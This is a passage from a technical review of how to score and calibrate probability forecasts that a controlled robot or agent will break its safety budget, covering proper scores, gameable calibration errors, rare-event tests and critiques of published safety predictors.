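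Violations are also few. If 1,000 runs each receive a forecast of 0.999, we should expect about one violation. But if the true violation probability is 0.3%, there is still about a 20% chance of seeing one or none, and the forecast would look correct. Widening the bin to include lower forecasts brings in more violations, but the point on the curve then combines runs with different forecasts. A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 could contain accurate forecasts of 0.92 and badly overconfident forecasts of 0.999, and an operator would treat those runs very differently.

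### Opposite errors in different groups

Suppose an assessor forecasts 0.95 for many runs, half by indoor robots and half by outdoor ones. The indoor robots keep the budget 99% of the time and the outdoor robots 91% of the time. The average is 0.95, so the point lies on the diagonal. But the outdoor robots break the budget in 9% of their runs, almost twice as often as the assessor forecast.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use "grouping loss" for the excess loss from giving one forecast to runs that the available information could have separated. In this example it is 0.04², or 0.0016, on the Brier scale. They point out that a calibration curve can't reveal it, because the curve uses only forecasts and outcomes. In their own, more extreme example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, so a constant forecast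 of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.16.

An engineer who has recorded other facts about the runs can use them to look for groups that received similar forecasts but had different violation rates. Lane describes a grouping diagram, which divides the runs in each bin into two groups with outcomes as different as possible and plots both. Some researchers require forecasts to match observed frequencies within every subgroup on a specified list, which is called multicalibration. This condition covers only the listed subgroups, and dividing the runs so finely leaves fewer violations to count in each.

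### Why the ECE rewards vague forecasts

The expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper score, so an assessor can sometimes lower it by hiding what they know. Suppose each of 100 runs is equally likely to be one of two kinds, which keep the budget with probability 0.98 and 0.70. An assessor who correctly says 0.98 or 0.70 for each run has an expected ECE of about 0.033. Always saying 0.84 reduces this to about 0.029, because all the runs then fall into one large group, whose observed frequency is less noisy.

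Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that this is a general problem. Replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never worsens an assessor's ECE, whatever the outcomes. The same is true of the other calibration measures then in use. In their example, the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If every distinct forecast forms its own group, an honest assessor has an ECE of at least 1/3, because each group contains a single outcome of 0 or 1. An assessor who always forecasts 0.5 has an ECE close to zero.

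An assessor who sees results along the way can also hide poor calibration by making false forecasts later. Suppose they honestly give 100 runs a 0.90 chance of staying within budget, and only 86 do. They then forecast 40 runs that are nearly over and certain to stay within budget. If they say 0.90 for those too, 126 of the 140 runs with that forecast will have stayed within budget, which is exactly 90% and removes the earlier gap of 0.04. Under the logarithmic score, the false forecasts would add 40 × 0.105, or about 4.2 nats, to the assessor's loss. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick with coin flips.

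### Calibration measures that keep forecasters honest

The Brier and logarithmic scores encourage honesty, but they don't measure calibration alone. Since 2024, several researchers have looked for calibration measures that are truthful, which here means the same as proper. Such a measure should also approach zero for calibrated assessors as runs accumulate, and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones.

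Hartline and colleagues found one for the case in which the assessor submits all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the runs are independent. For each bin, they add up the differences p − Y, square the total, and then divide the sum over all bins by n², where n is the number of runs:

(1/n²) Σ over bins (Σ in bin (p − Y))².

An ordinary squared calibration error also divides each bin's contribution by the size of the bin, which is what allows an assessor to gain by changing how runs fall into bins. Without that division, the expected value is

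(1/n²) Σ over bins (Σ in bin (p − q))² + (1/n²) Σ q(1 − q).

The second sum is taken over all runs and doesn't depend on the forecasts or the bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add. The first sum is zero if every p equals q. An honest assessor therefore can't do worse in expectation than a dishonest one.

A single bin would detect only the overall bias, so the usefulness of the measure depends on how the bins are chosen. Hartline and colleagues recommend splitting the forecasts into two bins at a random point between 0 and 1 and averaging over all possible points. For the 100 runs in the earlier example, the expected error is 0.00115 for the assessor who says 0.98 or 0.70 and 0.00134 for the one who always says 0.84, so the better-informed assessor now has the lower error. Lu and colleagues extend this approach to more than two outcomes, which would suit forecasts with several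 severity classes. In their image experiment, the truthful measures showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

The problem is harder if the assessor sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can then be perfectly truthful and also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose ten runs each have a 50% chance of keeping the budget, and the next ten are certain to keep it. There is a chance of about one in 1,000 that the first ten all break it. An honest assessor then has ten forecasts of 0.5 followed by violations and ten correct forecasts of 1, which looks like poor calibration. An assessor who keeps saying 0.5 ends up with ten violations in 20 runs and looks perfectly calibrated. Since the two records are otherwise identical, a measure that favours records that look calibrated will reward the dishonest assessor in this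 rare case. (This version of the argument assumes that the order of the runs doesn't matter, but their full proof does not.)

The result is less discouraging than it sounds because Gokul and colleagues also construct a measure under which the most an assessor can gain by lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of runs grows. The measure ignores small errors attributable to chance and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. However, combining proper scores doesn't guarantee a truthful measure. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that U-calibration, which is based on the worst result over all proper scoring rules, is not truthful even though each of those rules is.

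### Using the curve to correct forecasts

Despite its weaknesses, a calibration curve shows how to correct an assessor's forecasts, which an average score can't do. In the first table, runs with forecasts around 0.97 kept the budget 90% of the time, so when the same assessor next says 0.97, an engineer can read it as 0.90. An operator who cancels runs with a risk above 5% would cancel that run, because its corrected risk is 10%, although the stated risk was 3%.

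Recalibration replaces each forecast with the true frequency at which the constraint is kept in runs that receive that forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, under any proper score, this is the best possible adjustment based on the forecast alone. It removes the miscalibration and leaves the grouping loss unchanged. The assessor who said 0.99 or 0.80 would improve from a Brier score of 0.1199 to 0.1148 and match the best-informed assessor. The assessor who always says 0.84 would not improve and needs better information about the runs.

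With limited data, engineers usually fit a smooth or non-decreasing correction. Temperature scaling divides the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a single constant. For the assessor in the first table, a constant of 1.58 turns mean forecasts of 0.97, 0.86, 0.75 and 0.65 into 0.90, 0.76, 0.67 and 0.60. The observed frequencies were 0.90, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.67. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two constants, and isotonic regression can provide the correction as well as the plot. Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, notes that such methods need held-out data, meaning runs the engineer didn't use to build the predictor. A correction may also stop working if the policy changes. If an operator averages the forecasts of several calibrated assessors, the average generally needs its own correction, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain.

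Isotonic regression needs particular care for forecasts near certainty. If the five runs with the highest forecasts all kept the budget, the fitted frequency for them is 1. An engineer who uses that as the corrected forecast is treating violations as impossible after only five runs, and a single violation would then make the logarithmic loss infinite. Obregon describes the same problem in decision trees, where a standard remedy is the Laplace correction. After n runs with no violations, the correction gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same as Belzner and Wirsing's method. For five runs this is 6/7, or about 0.86, which is probably too cautious if the assessor had good reasons for saying 0.99, but it reflects how little five runs can establish.

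## Scoring forecasts when violations are rare

A well-tested policy may break its budget only a few times in 1,000 runs, and those few runs determine which assessor scores better. Suppose a cautious assessor gives every run a 1% chance of a violation and a confident one gives every run a 0.1% chance. Under any strictly proper score, the assessors' ranking depends only on the fraction of runs that break the budget.

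### Where the ranking switches

As in the earlier comparison of forecasts of 0.99 and 0.999, each violation costs the confident assessor 2.303 nats more than the cautious one under the logarithmic score, and each kept budget costs them 0.00905 nats less. If k of n runs break the budget, the cautious assessor's average lead is

2.312 × (k/n − 0.0039).

Under the Brier score it is

0.018 × (k/n − 0.0055).

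The cautious assessor therefore ranks first under the logarithmic score if more than 0.39% of runs break the budget, and under the Brier score if more than 0.55% do. In 1,000 runs, that means at least four violations for the logarithmic score and six for the Brier score. The last column of the table gives the highest violation rate that fits the record at 95% confidence, and the section on clean records explains this rate.

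| Violations in 1,000 runs | Leader (logarithmic score, total nats) | Leader (Brier score, total) | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confident, by 9.05 | Confident, by 0.099 | 0.30% |
| 3 | Confident, by 2.11 | Confident, by 0.045 | 0.77% |
| 4 | Cautious, by 0.20 | Confident, by 0.027 | 0.91% |
| 6 | Cautious, by 4.82 | Cautious, by 0.009 | 1.18% |
| 10 | Cautious, by 14.07 | Cautious, by 0.081 | 1.69% |

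With four violations, neither forecast fits well. A true rate of 0.1% produces four or more violations in 1,000 runs about 2% of the time, and a true rate of 1% produces four or fewer about 3% of the time. The cautious assessor's lead of 0.20 nats corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the true violation rate is 1%. The cautious assessor's expected lead under the logarithmic score is then 0.0141 nats per run, and the standard deviation of the difference from run to run is 0.230. The standard error of the average lead after n runs is 0.230/√n, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 1,070 runs. For the Brier score, the expected lead is 0.000081 and the standard deviation is 0.00179, which requires about 1,960 runs. In general, the number of runs is

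n = 4v(1 − v) / (v − t)²,

where v is the true violation rate and t is the rate at which the ranking switches.

Both scores use the same information here, the number of violations. The logarithmic score needs fewer runs only because its switching point is further from 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, its switching point is closer to the true rate than the Brier score's, so it needs more runs. The formula gives about 470 runs for the logarithmic score and 200 for the Brier score.

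But those two numbers are unreliable, because the formula assumes that the average lead follows a bell curve, and at a rate of 0.1%, 200 runs contain no violations about 82% of the time. After 200 runs, the confident assessor leads under the Brier score if there is at most one violation. This happens about 98% of the time if the true rate is 0.1%, but also about 40% of the time if it is 1%, so a lead at that stage is weak evidence that the confident assessor is right. The approximation works better for 1,070 runs at a rate of 1%, which contain about 11 violations on average. It puts the wrong assessor's chance of leading under the logarithmic score at 2.3%, and the exact figure is 1.8%.

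MacKay gives a simpler rule in *Who has the best probabilities?* that doesn't require the true probabilities. If two forecasters' probabilities differ by δ on average (as a root mean square), the standard error of the difference between their mean Brier scores is at most δ/√n. This bound is close to the actual standard error for events with roughly even chances, such as many football matches. For the two assessors, δ is 0.009, so they would need about 49,000 runs under this rule instead of 1,960. The number is larger because the rule replaces the factor 4v(1 − v) with its maximum of 1, and that factor is only 0.04 at a violation rate of 1%.

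### Records without violations

If every run keeps its budget, any strictly proper score ranks the assessors from lowest stated risk to highest, so an assessor who called violations impossible comes first. This is because the loss on a kept budget, in the threshold formula, is a sum over all thresholds below the stated risk, so it increases with the stated risk.

The differences between the assessors' scores are more informative than their ranking. After 300 runs without a violation, the assessor who said 0.1% leads the one who said 1% by 2.7 nats, a Bayes factor of 15. An assessor who said zero leads the one who said 0.1% by only 0.30 nats, a factor of 1.35. The 300 runs are therefore fairly strong evidence against 1%, but they hardly distinguish 0.1% from zero.

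If runs are independent and each breaks the budget with probability v, the chance that n runs all keep it is (1 − v)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when v is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so the 95% upper confidence limit on v after n clean runs is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.30%, which rules out the cautious assessor's 1% but does not establish the confident assessor's 0.1%. An operator needs 299 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1% at this confidence level, 2,995 to rule out 0.1%, and about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%.

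Clopper–Pearson limits also work for records with violations. If a record has k violations, the upper limit is the violation rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. These limits are called exact because they use the binomial distribution instead of approximating it with a bell curve. They suit rare events better than the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors", which gives an interval of zero width when there are no violations.

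*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a Clopper–Pearson limit as a fallback. Its method selects recorded runs for training an agent, based on comparisons of which short clips look safer. It then checks whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded the budget. In the main settings, the probability of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe runs is at most 10%. The certificate comes from a hypergeometric test, which is exact for sampling without replacement from a finite pool. If no selection passes, the method returns an uncertified selection of the highest-scoring runs. The fraction of the pool it takes equals the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the pool's share of safe runs.

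With 200 labels, a 25% target is realistic. If 30 of the labelled runs fall within the selection, the target can be met with up to four of them unsafe. A 1% target would not be achievable, because in a large pool it would require 230 labelled runs within the selection, all of them safe.

After four violations in 1,000 runs, Belzner and Wirsing's method gives a probability of about 0.50% that the next run will break the budget, while the upper limit is 0.91%. An assessor who believes 0.50% but reports the upper limit as the forecast, to be safe, should expect a worse score than if they had reported 0.50%.

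Assessors could learn more from runs without violations by forecasting the whole distribution of the cost. Runs with total costs of 24 and 0 both keep a budget of 25, but the first suggests that violations are more likely. *Forecaster's Dilemma* uses a simulation to compare two forecasts of 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. One forecast made extreme values too rare, and the better one was an equal mixture of that forecast and the true distribution. As the weighted scores concentrated on more extreme values, the tests favoured the worse forecast more often. The extreme region often contained no observations, and the forecast that gave it less probability then scored better. Unweighted scores avoided this problem because they used all the observations. However, most observations lie far from the limit, so an assessor could score well on the whole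 distribution and still misjudge the chance of a violation.

### Scoring only the runs that went wrong

People often examine forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If evaluators consider only the cases in which a disaster happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and his co-authors call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

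Suppose an operator applies the logarithmic score only to runs that broke their budgets. The confident assessor loses 6.9 nats per violation and the cautious one 4.6. An assessor who gave every run a 50% chance of a violation loses 0.69, and one who declared every violation certain loses nothing. The score leaves out the runs that kept their budgets, so it doesn't penalise false alarms. Scoring only the violations is an extreme version of multiplying the loss on them by ten.

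The problem also affects forecasts of quantities. In another simulation, Lerch and his co-authors compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knew the mean of each observation's distribution, the second gave the same correct overall distribution every time, and the "extremist" knew the mean but always added 2.5 to it. Their average logarithmic scores were 1.22, 1.42 and 5.90 over all observations, but 2.30, 3.03 and 1.88 on the largest 5%, where the extremist scored best. The perfect forecaster still scored best on that 5% only when observations were highly predictable, and rare violations seldom are.

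Real forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and his co-authors tested four models of quarterly American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters did worse than a simple baseline when they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. In those quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

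*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to describe a subtler version of the mistake. If an item sold nothing on a given day, any positive forecast of its average sales looks too high, even if the forecaster knew the exact sales rate. Evaluators who group forecasts by outcome will therefore find a bias in perfect forecasts.

Suppose half of all runs have a 1% risk of a violation and half have a 0.1% risk, and an assessor states each risk correctly. Among the runs with violations, the average stated risk is 0.92%. No one with the same information could have given better forecasts, but an investigator looking at these runs might conclude that the assessor failed to foresee the violations. Tichy recommends grouping runs by forecast rather than by outcome, as a calibration curve does.

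### Testing a difference in scores

Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test to decide whether one forecaster's lead could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between the two scores on each run and computes

√n × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences).

If the forecasters have the same expected score, this statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If nearby runs are correlated, the estimate of the standard deviation must include those correlations. The test works with any proper score and allows forecasts to vary from run to run.

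With ten violations in 1,000 runs, the cautious assessor's lead gives a statistic of 1.93 under the logarithmic score and 1.43 under the Brier score, neither of which is quite significant. With one violation, the confident assessor's lead under the logarithmic score gives a statistic of −2.9. Under the normal approximation, a result this extreme has a probability of about 0.4% if the two expected scores are equal. But the expected scores are equal when the true violation rate is 0.39%, and at that rate 1,000 runs contain at most one violation about 10% of the time. With no violations, the statistic is undefined because the standard deviation is zero. When both forecasts are constant, the operator can avoid these problems with an exact binomial test of whether the violation rate is above or below the switching point.

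The choice of score matters more when forecasts vary between runs. Lerch and his co-authors cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. It implies that if one of two forecasters is exactly right, the most powerful test for identifying that forecaster compares the probabilities the two gave to the whole record. This is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores.

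The Brier score gives less extra weight than the logarithmic score to violations that were forecast as unlikely. Suppose two assessors put the risk of one run at 1% and 0.1%, and the risk of another at 50% and 49.1%, and both runs break their budgets. The assessors' logarithmic scores differ by 2.30 on the first run and 0.018 on the second, so the first violation counts 127 times as much. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0179 and 0.0091, so the first violation counts about twice as much. The lemma doesn't apply when neither forecaster is exactly right. In a simulation of that case by Lerch and his co-authors, a score built from Brier scores detected the better forecast more often than the logarithmic score did.

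### Tests that allow stopping at any time

The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the operator chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every run can stop when the result suits them. Suppose the confident assessor is right and the true violation rate is 0.1%. A supporter of the cautious assessor could stop as soon as the cautious assessor leads under the logarithmic score. A single violation in the first 255 runs is enough to produce that lead, and there is a 22% chance of at least one.

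Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, analyse a kind of evidence that remains valid under this sort of checking and is easiest to understand as a bet. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the confident assessor at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were 0.1%. The sceptic uses Kelly's stakes, which maximise the growth of wealth if the cautious assessor's 1% is correct. Each kept budget then multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.

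If the confident assessor is right, the expected multiplier is

0.999 × (0.99/0.999) + 0.001 × 10 = 1,

so the sceptic has no expected gain. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that their wealth ever reaches c dollars to at most 1/c. An operator who rejects the confident assessor's forecasts when the sceptic has 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, however often they check.

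The logarithm of the sceptic's wealth is the cautious assessor's total lead under the logarithmic score, so 20 dollars corresponds to a lead of 3.0 nats. Two violations in the first 179 runs are enough to reach that lead, as are three in the first 435. Polson and his co-authors show that the average waiting time is approximately the required lead divided by the expected lead per run, plus a smaller correction. If the true violation rate is 1%, the ratio is 3.0/0.0141, or about 213 runs. The correction matters here because each violation multiplies the sceptic's wealth by ten, so the violation that brings it to 20 dollars usually takes it well past that amount. The actual average is between 213 and 377 runs.

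The same method can test the cautious assessor's 1%. A bettor who uses the confident assessor's 0.1% reaches 20 dollars after 332 clean runs. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 299, so checking after every run requires 33 more in this case. A bettor who claims that violations are impossible also reaches 20 dollars after 299 clean runs, but would lose everything at the first violation.

This kind of test also works for varying forecasts and dependent runs, provided that each forecast accounts for earlier outcomes. But it tests only whether an assessor's probabilities are exactly right. If the true violation rate is 0.3%, both assessors are wrong, and the sceptic may reach 20 dollars even though the confident assessor has the better expected logarithmic score.

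### Probabilities too small to check against outcomes

Some violations are so rare that a test of any practical length would probably contain none. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens (words or parts of words) whose probability of being the model's top-ranked output on a random input was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method for estimating these probabilities was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

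Wu and Hilton did not score the estimates against individual outcomes with the logarithmic or Brier score. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain a reference probability for each token, then compared the estimates with it. Their measure was the Itakura–Saito loss. If v is the true probability and r the estimate, the loss is

v/r − ln(v/r) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.70, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.40.

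The logarithmic score treats such errors the other way round. For very small probabilities, its excess loss is approximately

v × (r/v − ln(r/v) − 1),

so an estimate ten times too high costs 6.70v and one ten times too low costs 1.40v. The logarithmic score penalises an understatement of a small risk more than an overstatement by the same number of percentage points, but less than an overstatement by the same factor. The multiplier v also means that a tenfold error about a one-in-100,000 event counts 10,000 times as much as one about a one-in-a-billion event. Wu and Hilton wanted to avoid a measure dominated by the most probable tokens. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the ranking of the cautious and confident assessors would switch at a violation rate of 0.26%.

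The most accurate methods in Wu and Hilton's experiments used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for this. But often none of the sampled inputs produced the output, so the estimate was zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities.

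Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those reference probabilities in a real deployment. They propose a family of proper losses that remain finite when the estimate is zero. In terms of the threshold weights, they use

w(c) = (c + ε)^(−α),

where ε is a very small positive number. Without ε, setting α = 0 gives the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor have the same loss.

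Parulekar and Liu developed an estimator that breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely steps. Whether it beat earlier methods depended on α, a parameter of the loss used to score them. At α = 1.5, it did better than the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the earlier method won because it tended to overestimate the probabilities, and that loss penalises underestimates more heavily.

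Even with 4.3 billion inputs, the probabilities of the rarest tokens remain considerably uncertain. Parulekar and Liu note that a reference probability of one in a billion is based on about four occurrences and has a standard error of about 48% of its value. For exactly four occurrences, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limits are about 0.25 and 2.4 in a billion. Some of an estimator's measured error on such tokens may therefore come from error in the reference probability.

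More recent methods estimate the risk of complete harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. It samples from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem more likely to become harmful.

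An operator with a good simulator could use similar methods to estimate a policy's violation probability and compare forecasts with that estimate instead of waiting for violations. The comparison would be only as reliable as the simulator, and Wu and Hilton warn that events extremely rare in training can become more common in deployment.

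## How published safety predictors are trained and scored

Designers of neural networks that predict violations can use the logarithmic score, also called cross-entropy, as the training loss. After training, they often report other measures, such as the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

Cross-entropy, or logarithmic loss, suits training because it corrects confident mistakes quickly. A network typically computes the log odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)) and converts them to a probability p, and each training step changes the network in proportion to the slope of the loss in z. This slope is p − Y for the logarithmic loss and 2(p − Y)p(1 − p) for the Brier loss. The Brier slope is close to zero whenever p is near 0 or 1, even if the forecast is wrong. If p is 0.999 and the run breaks its budget, the logarithmic slope is 0.999 and the Brier slope is about 0.002, so the logarithmic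 loss produces a correction about 500 times as large.

### Predicting safety from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to predict whether a camera-controlled system will be safe a given number of frames later. The networks receive a short sequence of recent images, but not the system's position or the physics of its motion. A simulated racing car is safe if it is on the track, a simulated cart-pole is safe if the pole is within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical "donkey car" is safe if it is in the right-hand lane. The paper formally defines safety at a single moment, so a car that leaves the track and returns by that moment counts as safe. A cost budget would also count the time off the track.

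For the racing car, Mao and colleagues collected 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. For the cart-pole, they collected 90,000 for each of the four sets. For the donkey car, people had to label over 10,000 images, which took 5 to 10 hours.

Published work has compared two designs of safety predictor. A monolithic predictor maps camera images directly to a probability of safety. A composite predictor first forecasts what the camera will see, usually in compressed form, and a second network then classifies that forecast as safe or unsafe. The monolithic predictors and the classifiers were trained with cross-entropy loss.

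Unsafe examples were sometimes scarce, so Mao and colleagues resampled the training data until safe and unsafe examples were equally common. This has the same effect as multiplying the loss on unsafe examples by a constant factor. If 90% of the original examples were safe, the factor is nine, and a network that minimises the loss perfectly outputs 0.68 when the true probability of safety is 0.95.

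Recalibration on data with the original proportions can undo this shift. Mao and colleagues tried seven methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and kept whichever gave the lowest ECE. Choosing by the Brier or logarithmic score would have been safer, because vague forecasts can lower the ECE. Recalibration reduced the ECE in 71 of their 72 combinations of predictor, system and horizon, and the Brier score also in 71.

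These are the results for two composite predictors of whether the racing car will be safe 60 frames ahead. The LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The VQ-Transformer represents each image as a set of discrete codes and processes all the recent images together. F1 is an accuracy measure that penalizes both false "safe" predictions and missed safe cases.

| Composite predictor | ECE after recalibration | Brier score after recalibration | F1 |
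|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0002 | 0.1666 | 86.0% |
| VQ-Transformer | 0.0008 | 0.0600 | 94.6% |

The LSTM has the lower ECE, but the VQ-Transformer has a much better Brier score. Both predictors are scored at the same base rate and have almost no measured calibration error, so nearly all of the difference in Brier score must come from resolution. An operator should prefer the VQ-Transformer because it is much better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

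The difference in ECE between the LSTM and the VQ-Transformer is not meaningful. With 60,000 independent test samples in ten equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor with the LSTM's Brier score would have an ECE of about 0.004 from chance alone, and one with the VQ-Transformer's Brier score would have about 0.0025. Both published values are far lower. Mao and colleagues state that they computed their measures on the test set, but values this low would be easier to explain if they came from the data used to fit the recalibration, or from fewer bins.

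It is also hard to reconcile the recalibrated composite LSTM's ECE of 0.0007 with its Brier score of 0.2635 for the racing car 180 frames ahead. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't do worse than that. Wide bins could explain the discrepancy. If a bin mixed forecasts of 0.38 and 0.62 for cases that all had a 50% chance of being safe, it would add almost nothing to the ECE but have a Brier score of 0.264.

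The Brier score must be at least the square of the ECE, whatever bins are used. Grouping forecasts only lets errors cancel, so the ECE can't exceed the average absolute error, and the square of the average absolute error can't exceed the average squared error, which is the Brier score. Eight of the 144 pairs of results break this rule. For example, a recalibrated monolithic predictor for the donkey car has an ECE of 0.1286, whose square is 0.0165, but a Brier score of only 0.0042. The two numbers in each of these pairs can't both be correct for the same forecasts and outcomes. They may come from different data or training runs, or one may be a copying error.

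The results therefore support the general finding that recalibration helped, but they are too unreliable for close comparisons between predictors. The 60-frame example is mathematically possible, and its difference in Brier score is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from the same set of results.

Mao and colleagues also put an error bound around each forecast using conformal prediction, which sets bounds from errors on held-out data. They sorted the forecasts into bins and repeatedly resampled each bin. They then set each bin's bound so that the gap between mean forecast and observed frequency stayed below it in about 95% of the resamples. On test data the bounds held 96% to 99% of the time. They averaged 0.092 for the racing car, so a typical forecast of 0.97 would have a range from 0.88 to 1. An operator who needs to distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.3% risk would learn little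 from a range that wide. The bound also applies to the average over a bin, so an individual forecast in that bin may be further off.

Mao and colleagues list F1, the false positive rate, the ECE and the Brier score as evaluation measures, but not the logarithmic score, although it was their training loss. Reporting it would have required care, because isotonic regression can produce forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

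### Learning from accept-or-reject labels

Mao and colleagues had a safety label for the moment they wanted to predict. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) considers an agent whose designers can't write down the cost or the budget but can label a run as acceptable or not. The estimator learns from these labels how much each step contributed to a violation.

The estimator gives each step t a number u_t, which is never negative. The estimated probability that the run has not broken the constraint is

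P(no violation) = exp(−(u_0 + u_1 + … + u_(T−1))),

where T is the number of steps. The logarithm of this probability is minus the sum of the contributions. Each further step multiplies the probability by a factor between 0 and 1, so the probability can never recover. This is appropriate for a budget, because later steps can't undo a violation.

If U is the total of the contributions, the cross-entropy loss is U for an acceptable run and −ln(1 − exp(−U)) for a violation. Suppose 500 steps contribute 0.0002 each. The total is 0.1, so the estimated probability of no violation is 0.905, and the loss is 2.35 if the run broke the constraint. If one of those steps contributed a further 3, the probability would fall to 0.045 and the loss to 0.046. But a contribution of 3 would also add 3 to the loss on every acceptable run that contained the same kind of step. Training therefore assigns large contributions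 to steps that occur mainly in runs that broke the constraint. Low and colleagues cap each step's contribution at 7 for numerical stability.

The estimator evaluates a run it has already observed. Someone who knew the cost and the budget would give that run a probability of 0 or 1, so a value in between reflects the estimator's uncertainty about the rule. To forecast the next run, an assessor could average the estimates over many runs of the same policy.

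Low and colleagues use the estimator to train the agent. They want at least 90% of its runs to be acceptable, but standard training methods need a limit on an expected sum of costs, so they require the average of U to be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets this limit also has an average estimated probability of at least 0.9. The limit can be much stricter than the original requirement. If the estimator gives 95% of runs a U of 0 and the other 5% a U of 7, the average probability is 0.95, which meets the requirement, but the average U is 0.35, more than three times the limit.

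They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25. They used the simulator's true costs to label the run so far, every 20 steps on most tasks and every 5 on the rest. The agent never saw the costs or the budget. On the eight tasks in the main results, its average cost was between 11.3 and 24.1. A simpler estimator that also saw neither exceeded 25 on five of the eight, although it used more labelled runs. A standard method that saw the true costs exceeded 25 on three.

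These are average costs, so the 24.1 on the Walker2d task, for example, doesn't show whether the agent reached the 90% target. In a small additional experiment with 100 human-labelled runs for each repetition, Low and colleagues did measure the rate of runs without a violation, and it was higher for their method than for two alternatives.

The paper describes the estimator's probabilities as calibrated, but the plot it relies on shows only that the estimator separates runs that kept the budget from runs that exceeded it well. The plot shows the probabilities against the true total cost, and they are high for totals below 25 and fall sharply above it. Because the true cost determines whether a run kept the budget, the plot groups runs by outcome, and a calibration curve would have to group them by forecast. The main text reports no ECE, Brier score or logarithmic score for the estimator. Its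 accuracy on held-out labels was between 89% and 97% before the agent's training began.

### Collision risk for different robots

A third study, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), does report both the ECE and the Brier score, for predictions of how a robot's actions will turn out. It describes a system for choosing a robot's next actions. One component suggests up to 16 short sequences of actions, and a neural network predicts how each would turn out over the next two seconds, including the probability of a collision. A fixed set of rules about the robot's shape, speed and stopping distance then rejects any unsafe sequence, whatever the network predicted. Different robots can share the network, but each has its own rules. Zhong and colleagues work for a robotics company and have tested the system only in simulation.

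Their collision predictor learned from a variant of cross-entropy called focal loss. It multiplies the logarithmic loss by a power of one minus the probability given to what happened, so examples that the network already predicts well count for less. Zhong and colleagues chose it because collisions are rare, at about 12% of their examples. However, the change makes the loss improper. With a power of 2, a common choice, the expected loss when the probability of no collision is q is

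−q(1 − p)² ln p − (1 − q)p² ln(1 − p).

If q is 0.95, the best forecast is about 0.75, so a network that minimised this loss perfectly would report a 5% risk as about 25%. However, the paper's plot of one trained network shows overconfident forecasts before correction, so other effects of training must have outweighed this underconfidence.

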